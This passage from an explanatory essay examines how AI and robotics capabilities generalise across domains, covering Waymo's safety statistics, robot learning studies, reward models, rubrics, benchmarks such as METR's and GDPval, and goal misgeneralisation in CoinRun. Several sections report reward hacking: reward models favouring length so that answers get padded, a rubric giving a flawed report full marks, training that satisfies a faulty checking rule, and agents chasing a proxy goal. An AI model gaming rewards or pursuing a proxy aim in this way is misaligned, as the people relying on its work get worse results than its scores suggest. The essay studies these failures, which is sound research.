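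Expansion then sped up. Waymo had regular service in six metropolitan areas before February 2026, when it added four more (WLRN, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*). By September it served 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The first six areas took about seven years, and the next eight took about seven months. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

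In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo credits the pace of its expansion to a "generalizable Driver" (its name for the sensors, computers and software together) and a standard operating procedure for new cities. The pace supports this claim, since it would be hard to explain if every city needed a new method. But money also helped, as Waymo had recently raised $16 billion, and most of the new cities are warm.

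### What Waymo reused, rebuilt and checked again

Waymo still prepares a detailed three-dimensional map of each city's streets, then checks the system there in stages. The cars typically drive with a specialist on board, then without one, then with invited passengers, and finally with anyone who has the app. A Waymo spokesperson told InsideEVs that the company would serve riders in its next cities only once it had "properly validated" the technology there.

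These checks seem to be getting shorter. In San Antonio, Waymo announced driverless operations in November 2025, invited its first passengers in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in October, eleven months after the announcement. In Tampa, it went from announcement to full opening in about three months, from July to October 2026. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced both openings on the same day. The number of available cars may explain some of the difference, so these dates don't measure the technical work alone.

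Driving in snow required new equipment, because slush on a camera hides the road and more training data can't make it visible. The Robot Report describes an automatic cleaning system with heating elements that keeps the sensors clear on Waymo's sixth-generation Driver, which combines new hardware with software that learned from earlier driving. Waymo (2025) says the same Driver can handle foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver, and that it had collected tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow. According to Quartz (2026), the training runs were in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.

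| Change | What Waymo reused | What it added or rebuilt | What it had to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another warm city | Sensors and driving software | A map, depots and local data | Local streets and driving habits |
| Freeways | The same cars | Driving behaviour for high speeds | Merging, long-range detection and safe stopping |
| Snowy cities | Experience from earlier driving | Heated sensors and winter data | Vision and grip in different kinds of snow |
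| A new model of car | Most of the software | Sensor positions and vehicle controls | The whole system, with a specialist on board at first |

By the definition used here, adding another warm city is mostly a difference of degree, because the company repeats the same process with more data. Adding snow was partly a difference of kind, because the company had to replace some of the equipment that supplies the system's inputs. But not every change in the sixth generation was for snow. dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) notes that the new technology was also meant to cut costs, and that Waymo launched it in sunny San Diego as well as Denver.

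Waymo had also planned to open in Detroit and Las Vegas in 2026, but neither was among the 14 cities in September. Las Vegas rarely gets snow, so Detroit's absence is weak evidence that snow caused the delay.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

A company can show fairly quickly that its cars can drive in a new city, but it takes far longer to show that they rarely kill anyone there. About one person dies on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so even a dangerous system could go a long time without a death.

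Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−rn)

To find the 95% upper limit on r, we look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

For this upper limit to be as low as one death per 100 million miles, n must be 300 million. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation with a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. Showing that a system is at least twice as safe as human drivers takes twice as many.

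Waymo had driven over 200 million autonomous miles by February 2026, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). If none of those miles had involved a fatal crash, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles. With one fatal crash, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the limit rises to about 2.4.

Whether the count is zero depends on which crashes we include. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes people killed when their stopped cars were hit. A fair comparison has to use the same rule for Waymo and human drivers when deciding which crashes to include.

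The calculation also assumes one constant rate, and this is why miles in Phoenix can't settle the rate in Denver. Suppose a system has 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on dry roads and 4 on snowy ones. These numbers are invented. If 1% of its miles are snowy, its overall rate is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.535

or about half the human rate. If the company expands until 30% of its miles are snowy, the overall rate becomes

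0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 4 = 1.55

and the system is now more dangerous than the average driver, although nothing about it has changed. The earlier record would probably have given no warning. Two million snowy miles at this rate would pass without a fatal crash 92% of the time.

This is the gap between domains in the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but the failures are so rare that testing can hardly measure them. Fifty thousand snowy miles without a death would give an upper limit of 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles, which rules out almost nothing. At 200,000 miles a week, a city would need almost 29 years to reach 300 million. New software and hardware add to the problem because the old miles were driven by a somewhat different system.

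Developers therefore have to assume that some of the evidence carries over. This is reasonable for skills such as stopping for a red light, which hardly differ between Phoenix and Tampa. The assumption is much weaker for stopping on ice, so test-track and simulated driving matter more for that skill.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Less serious crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The 95% interval for the 85% figure was wide, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes were still rare. A later update on Waymo's website, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, put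 the reduction in crashes with a serious injury or a death at about 90%.

These large differences are good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people on the roads they used. But the company did the analysis itself, and the figures for human drivers depend on estimates of how many crashes go unreported. The comparison in the 2025 paper also covers only surface streets in four warm places, so it provides little evidence about driving on freeways or in winter weather, which Waymo has since added.

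Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, has argued that Waymo has driven too few miles to settle whether its cars reduce deaths. He also objects to judging safety by an average alone, because a car can be safer overall and still have a dangerous flaw that regulators should make its developer fix. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin and Atlanta drove past stopped school buses, a problem that a low overall injury rate would not have revealed.

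### Teaching a robot in many rooms

Robot researchers have much less data than Waymo, but they can run experiments that would be unsafe with cars. Many use imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates a task and a network learns to produce similar movements. These researchers have to decide whether to collect more demonstrations in the same room or in another.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested this by varying the numbers of places, objects and demonstrations separately. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The tasks included pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat, facing forwards.

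Performance in new places improved as the researchers added places and objects, and the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β · Xᵅ

Here X is the number of training environments, objects or environment-object pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. With both 8 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or about 400 and 1,600 in total. This fits the result of Maurer and colleagues that more examples of existing tasks can't replace a greater variety of tasks.

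The researchers then taught the robots two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, using 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations of each. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. Across all four tasks, success rates ranged from 85% to 92.5% in eight unfamiliar environments. The researchers tested each new task 40 times, with two unfamiliar objects in every environment.

Going from good to nearly perfect performance takes many more environments and objects. For the mouse task, 32 pairs of environments and objects gave a score of 0.933. Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many, but they didn't test the prediction.

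Moving from familiar rooms to unfamiliar ones changed the problem only in degree, but this depended on the robot already being able to interpret images. When the researchers replaced its pretrained vision network with one trained from scratch on the robot data, the score on the pouring task fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each network learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't show how to make a robot that can do many.

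### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes RT-2, a 2023 Google model that supplied much of the design for a broader robot. Its developers took a model pretrained on text and images from the web and trained it to output robot movements. RT-2 could move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, though she did not appear in the robot data. Such vision-language-action models were a change in kind because they gave robots access to knowledge that no collection of robot recordings contained.

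Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built on this design. Its paper *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a two-armed wheeled robot. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a smaller step, such as "pick up the pillow", then produces the movements. The team collected about 400 hours of data from such robots in around 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other types of robot and captioned images from the web.

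The researchers tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data, with 10 trials of each task. It put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets, which usually took two to five minutes. The score was the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

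In a controlled version of the test, the team trained models on data from 3 to 104 places while keeping the number of examples the same. Performance in mock homes generally improved with more places. The model trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. When the team removed the other sources of data, even training on data from the test homes gave much worse results.

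Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives figures for a test in which the robot had to move objects from categories it had never handled:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 94% |
| Without web data | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 49% |
| Without data from stationary robots in other homes | 31% |

The full model scored 94% on unfamiliar categories but only 83% on familiar ones. Unfamiliarity probably didn't make the objects easier, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Comparing the rows is more useful, and it shows positive transfer from robots with different bodies.

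Most of the improvement in π0.5's experiments came from more varied data. But the developers could use that data only because the model can learn from text, images and movements together. A robot controller that accepted only joint positions could not have learned from captions.

Three homes is also a very small sample. Even if the robot fails in a type of kitchen that makes up 63% of all kitchens, a test in three random homes has a 5% chance of missing that type. (The 3/n rule works only for larger samples.) With 30 homes, the same 5% chance applies to a type that makes up about 10% of kitchens.

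### Toyota's blind tests

Small trials make it hard to tell whether one robot model is better than another. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With 35 successes in 50, it runs from about 55% to 82%. The people running the trials may also unintentionally give a favoured model easier starting conditions.

The Toyota Research Institute addressed both problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots, usually 50 for each combination of task, model and condition. The evaluators didn't know which model they were testing. A program randomized the order of the trials, and a transparent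 image of the intended scene helped people put the objects in the same positions each time.

After fine-tuning on a particular task, the broad models did better overall than models trained on that task alone. The advantage was larger in altered conditions. Of 16 familiar tasks in simulation, the broad models were significantly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under altered ones. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, a broad model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a specialist trained on all of them.

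Without that further training, the broad models were no better overall than the specialists, and on real robots under normal conditions they were worse. After the tests, the team found an error in how they had scaled the training data, which may have worsened these models' results. The study supports broad pretraining as a way to learn each new task with less data, but it doesn't show that one model can replace all the specialists.

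### What changed in π0.7?

Adding more varied demonstrations can also create contradictions. One person may fold a T-shirt quickly, another may fold it slowly, and a third may drop it. If a model sees the same shirt and the same instruction in each recording, it cannot tell which movements to imitate. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply mixing such data makes a model average the different strategies and perform poorly.

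The developers solved this by adding more information to the model's instructions. During training, labels give the length of each attempt, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, the developers ask for a fast, high-quality attempt with no mistakes. The labels let them train on failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat the mistakes. A second model can also generate a picture of the next goal, such as an open fridge, which specifies details that are hard to put into words.

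The conflicting examples, like the receipts for wine, make sense only after the system gets another input. More recordings with the old labels would have repeated the conflict, so this was a change in kind, although the basic network stayed much the same.

Physical Intelligence's results suggest that its π0.7 model can recombine skills. The company had collected no examples of laundry folding on a pair of large industrial arms, but π0.7 folded T-shirts with them in 80% of attempts, according to The Decoder. This matched the success rate of experienced human operators who had folded shirts with a smaller robot and were trying the large one for the first time.

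The robot was less successful with an air fryer. When told only to load a sweet potato into it, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the team searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related recordings in a public dataset. The model had therefore been trained on some examples of the appliance, though not on the full task.

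### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, ran the largest home test of 2026. In September it reported results for Helix 2.5, a model pretrained on a collection of human behaviour called Index. Figure trained the robots on each chore elsewhere, then sent them to 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without further training. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

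The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, in *免特訓直接上工！*, reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of 420 trials. The success rate was 67% for making a bed, 62% for folding towels and 40% for tidying toys. A model without the pretraining had a success rate of only 9%. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same. If the company's results hold up, they are strong evidence that the pretraining data is valuable. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent researchers had reviewed them.

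A 56% success rate is impressive in an unfamiliar home but too low for everyday use. If success on each chore were independent, a robot given five chores would finish them all only about 6% of the time. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. At success rates this low, a few hundred trials are enough to measure progress. If home robots become so reliable that rare accidents are the main concern, their developers will face the same measurement problem as Waymo.

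Companies still narrow the domain or train their models for it. During a ten-month pilot at BMW's factory in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts, but BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network. Physical Intelligence's newest service, announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), asks customers to upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model on it. The robot maker 1X plans to let owners of its home robot NEO book a remote human expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

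## How can success be defined and measured when the tasks cannot be listed in advance?

Figure could count its robots' successes because anyone can see whether a bed is made. Success is even easier to measure in Go, where a short program can apply the rules to determine who won. It is harder to measure when a manager asks an assistant for a report on which of three offices the firm should rent. A program can check the report's length and spelling but not whether the advice is good, and the manager may not know that either until the firm has moved in.

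Developers need to define success both for the reward in training and for the test of the finished system. Training on mathematics and code improves performance on other tasks only unevenly, so developers have also looked for rewards that apply directly to tasks like writing an office report. When a program can't judge the answer, they usually have a model do it.

### Learned reward models

One approach starts with people's preferences. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick:

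P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to write answers with high scores. People only have to recognise the better of two reports, so nobody has to define a good one.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined this method with supervised fine-tuning to train InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so changing the objective improved instruction following more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

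But a reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, including things they didn't mean to reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and the biases of the people who made the comparisons. If the better of two answers is usually the longer one, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model will then learn to pad its answers. Reward models also need many comparisons.

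### Rubrics scored by another model

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually with a reference answer to work from. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a second model acted as the judge and checked each answer against the rubric. In one version of the method, the reward is

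r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten.

The researchers used these rewards to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which physicians wrote marking criteria. The table shows results for models trained on some of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. For the rubric-trained models in the table, the reward was the single mark out of ten.

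| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Grading with rubrics clearly beat giving a mark out of ten without one, and a model could write the rubrics about as well as people could if it had a good answer to work from. In another comparison, a fixed list of general criteria such as "the response is concise" did worse than a separate rubric for each question, because it missed what each question required.

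In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. But the rubric-trained model also did up to 7% better on multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed answers, than a model trained on scores given without a rubric.

A rubric can still reward a bad answer. Suppose the manager's request for a report comes with a folder of emails, one of which mentions that an employee uses a wheelchair. Report A recommends an office on the fourth floor of a building with no lift. Report B recommends a ground-floor office but leaves out the length of the lease. The rubric below is invented, but it uses the weights from Gunjal and colleagues.

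| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the rent of all three offices | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends one office and gives reasons | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers travel times for staff | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses the length of each lease | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Includes a summary table | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids made-up figures | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **4.6 / 4.6 = 100%** | **3.9 / 4.6 = 85%** |

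Report A gets full marks even though one of the staff can't get into the office it recommends, and training would make reports like it more common. Adding a criterion about access would fix only this case, just as a rule about replacing fluids would have fixed only MYCIN's advice on cholera. The next report might have a different flaw that the criteria miss, such as recommending an office above a nightclub.

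Pitfall criteria are meant to catch such mistakes, but Gunjal and colleagues found that removing them made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that useful criteria of this kind are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate how the model will go wrong. A judge that gives one overall mark can account for problems that aren't on the list, which may partly explain why that version did better than the weighted sum.

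Rubrics can also help where a program can already check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than either alone.

### Checkers that work across subjects

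Many questions have a right answer that a simple program can't recognise. A student who writes "the price goes up because fewer sellers remain" may be correct even if the answer key has "reduced supply raises the equilibrium price". In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their collection of exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For questions from many subjects, the figure was 45.4%.

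Their solution is a checker model that takes the question, an expert's reference answer and the last step of the response, and judges whether the two answers match. The reward can be a plain 1 or 0, or it can reflect the checker's confidence. To build a checker that needs less compute, the researchers collected 160,000 judgements from a 72-billion-parameter model and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. They then used this checker to train another model on school mathematics and on college questions from subjects including medicine, law and economics.

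They compared the checker with a rule that looked for the reference answer in the response, and varied the number of training questions:

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, checker | Many subjects, rule | Many subjects, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

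When the rule judged the answers, more data eventually made the model worse, probably because it had learned to satisfy a rule that misjudged many answers. On the many-subject questions, it got worse from the start. When the checker judged the answers instead, more data helped. Replacing the rule was a change of kind by the definition used here, and further improvement was then a matter of degree.

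The evidence that the checker is accurate is weaker. Su and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter model nearly always agreed with GPT-4o about which answers were right, but two models can make the same mistake. They also scored the final tests with the 72-billion-parameter model, the same model the checker had learned from.

The method also depends on having a reference answer. Exam boards write one for every question, but nobody has one for the office report, because anyone who did wouldn't need the assistant. The checker also evaluates only the last step, so a response can earn the reward with bad reasoning.

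### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough to use

Even in programming, where code either passes its tests or doesn't, tests may not be enough to measure success. In *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without further work.

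Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, while the programmers who originally did the 18 tasks took an average of 1.3 hours. So the agent saved some work, but much less than passing the tests would suggest.

METR's staff didn't maintain those projects, and 15 submissions is a small sample. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

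The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the models' changes that passed the automatic tests weren't good enough to merge. Some had untidy code, while others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

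METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer can revise a change after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems, and the newest model in the study was from 2025.

Developers give up consistency when they replace an automatic test with human judgement. A test gives the same result every time, though it misses much of what maintainers care about. Maintainers consider all of it, but they approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted.

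### Time horizons in different domains

Comparing progress across domains requires a common unit, and METR uses time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from published results on nine benchmarks. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses, its model of success is

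P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

where h is the horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6, its average on METR's own tasks.

For science questions, competition mathematics and software, the best models in early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, was doubling only about every 20 months.

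Such differences mean that a single horizon can't describe how well a model will do a job that combines several kinds of task, such as an office move. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes for written analysis and 2 minutes for using websites. With β at 0.6, it has a 61% chance of completing an hour's analysis of the three offices, but only a 20% chance of completing a ten-minute booking for the removal van. If the two are independent, it has a 12% chance of completing both.

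Time isn't a sensible measure of difficulty for every kind of task. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because finding a fact in a long video isn't much harder than finding it in a short one. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty for freelance programming jobs, since it had no significant relationship with an OpenAI model's success on them.

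These levels are now out of date. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This figure mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It compares the horizon to the work of a new employee or an outside contractor, because someone who knows the job well can often do the same task faster.

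This evidence has a bias that longer tasks won't remove. METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Researchers therefore know most about progress in domains where success was already fairly easy to define.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Nobody can list every task that an office assistant might be given, but researchers can sample paid work that people have already done. Two 2025 benchmarks that used this method produced very different results.

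*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

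In these first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A model that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses finished projects bought from freelancers. The 240 projects, most of them from the online marketplace Upwork, included architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis. They had taken people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Evaluators compared the AI system's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

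The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of projects, or about six of them. Many failures were basic. Nearly 18% of submissions contained corrupted or unusable files, about 36% were incomplete, and one system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Both sets of scores come from 2025 models, so we can use them as a baseline for measuring progress but not to judge how well current models would do.

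OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% in GDPval and succeeded in 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The grading standards probably don't explain much of this difference. When GPT-5 lost a comparison in GDPval, experts most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and they rated only about 29% of the losing work bad or worse. By that count, roughly four-fifths of all its GDPval work was usable, so judging it by what a client would accept might have raised its score.

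The main difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has far more design, audio, video and three-dimensional modelling. Many of its projects require the system to look at a drawing or play a game to see whether it works, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the systems often couldn't check their own work in this way. The few successes included report writing and code for interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks. Task length also matters, since even within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and did steadily worse on longer ones.

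Mazeika and colleagues also tried scoring each project with a detailed rubric, but gave it up because they found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Report A has the same problem. They instead had three people judge the work as a whole.

Evaluators agree easily when nearly every project fails, so the 94.4% agreement between Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators isn't necessarily better than GDPval's 71%. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce more complex work.

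Neither benchmark tests whether a system can find out what the job is. In both, someone had already written the instructions and gathered the files, and the tasks exclude work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this ability by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context. The manager who asks for help with an office move is likely to give an assistant even less detail.

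### Do benchmark scores have a common cause?

If performance in every domain depended on one general ability, developers wouldn't have to test each domain separately. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a general factor, g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that having many abilities counts as general intelligence in this sense only if those abilities are correlated.

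AI models' scores are correlated too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed them in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, then repeats the process on the differences that remain. Epoch AI found one large component, which it calls general capability. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at agent tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, and Epoch AI called this profile "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

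Epoch AI also combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is useful for comparing models tested on different benchmarks. It correlates with most of the 41 benchmarks, but Epoch AI acknowledges that this is expected because the index is built from them.

The correlations may have a less interesting explanation. Suppose two companies each release a model every year and work on mathematics and law separately. One company's models are always slightly better at mathematics, and the other's at law.

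| Year | Company A: mathematics, law | Company B: mathematics, law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20, 24 | 24, 20 |
| 2024 | 50, 54 | 54, 50 |
| 2025 | 80, 84 | 84, 80 |

In any one year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. But across all six models, the rank correlation between the two subjects is 0.83, because both companies improved their models in both subjects every year. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Spearman didn't have this problem, because the children he studied were not a series of yearly releases, each better than the last.

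Researchers also disagree about how many factors underlie language models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. ARC-AGI-3 was an extreme example when it was released.

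A common factor could also come from shared training, which is neither a general ability nor a separate effort in each area. Pretraining a larger model on more text can improve its performance in both mathematics and law, even if the two have little else in common. The correlations would then be a good guide to how the next model will perform if developers train it in the same way, but a poor guide to performance in a domain that neither the training data nor the benchmarks cover.

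Comparing finished models can't show which explanation is right, because their developers changed so many things at once. Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others are more informative. If one general ability determined the scores, training that improved mathematics by raising that ability should have improved most other scores too. But when Cheng and colleagues gave two models the same mathematics training, the models' scores on other tests often moved in opposite directions.

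## Can abilities carry over to a new domain while the intended aim does not?

An imperfect reward or rubric can teach a system the wrong aim, but so can a reward that is right in every training case, if the wrong aim would have earned the same reward as the intended one. Nobody notices the error in the narrow domain because both aims lead to the same behaviour there, but they may lead to different behaviour in a wider one.

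A system can keep its abilities in new conditions but pursue an aim other than the intended one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a delivery robot moves to a new building. It would have lost an ability if it started bumping into the walls. But if it avoids every obstacle and leaves each parcel at the third door on the left, because that was the right office in the old building, only the intended aim has failed to carry over.

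### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game whose levels are generated by a program. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random.

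| Aim | Coin at the end | Coin somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 points | 10 points |
| Go to the end | 10 points | 0, unless the agent hits the coin by accident |

The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, agents that reached it kept moving right in all 114 trials, so they hadn't learned to seek the wall next to the coin's old position either.

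Agents often get the coin by accident in this game, because it is often on their way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

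Under the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the gap between the domains is large because the two aims always lead to the same behavior in the old domain but often lead to different behavior in the new one. The joint error is small because an agent that goes for the coin does well in both. On this analysis, the wider domain differs only in degree, and the developers just need examples where the two aims lead to different behavior.

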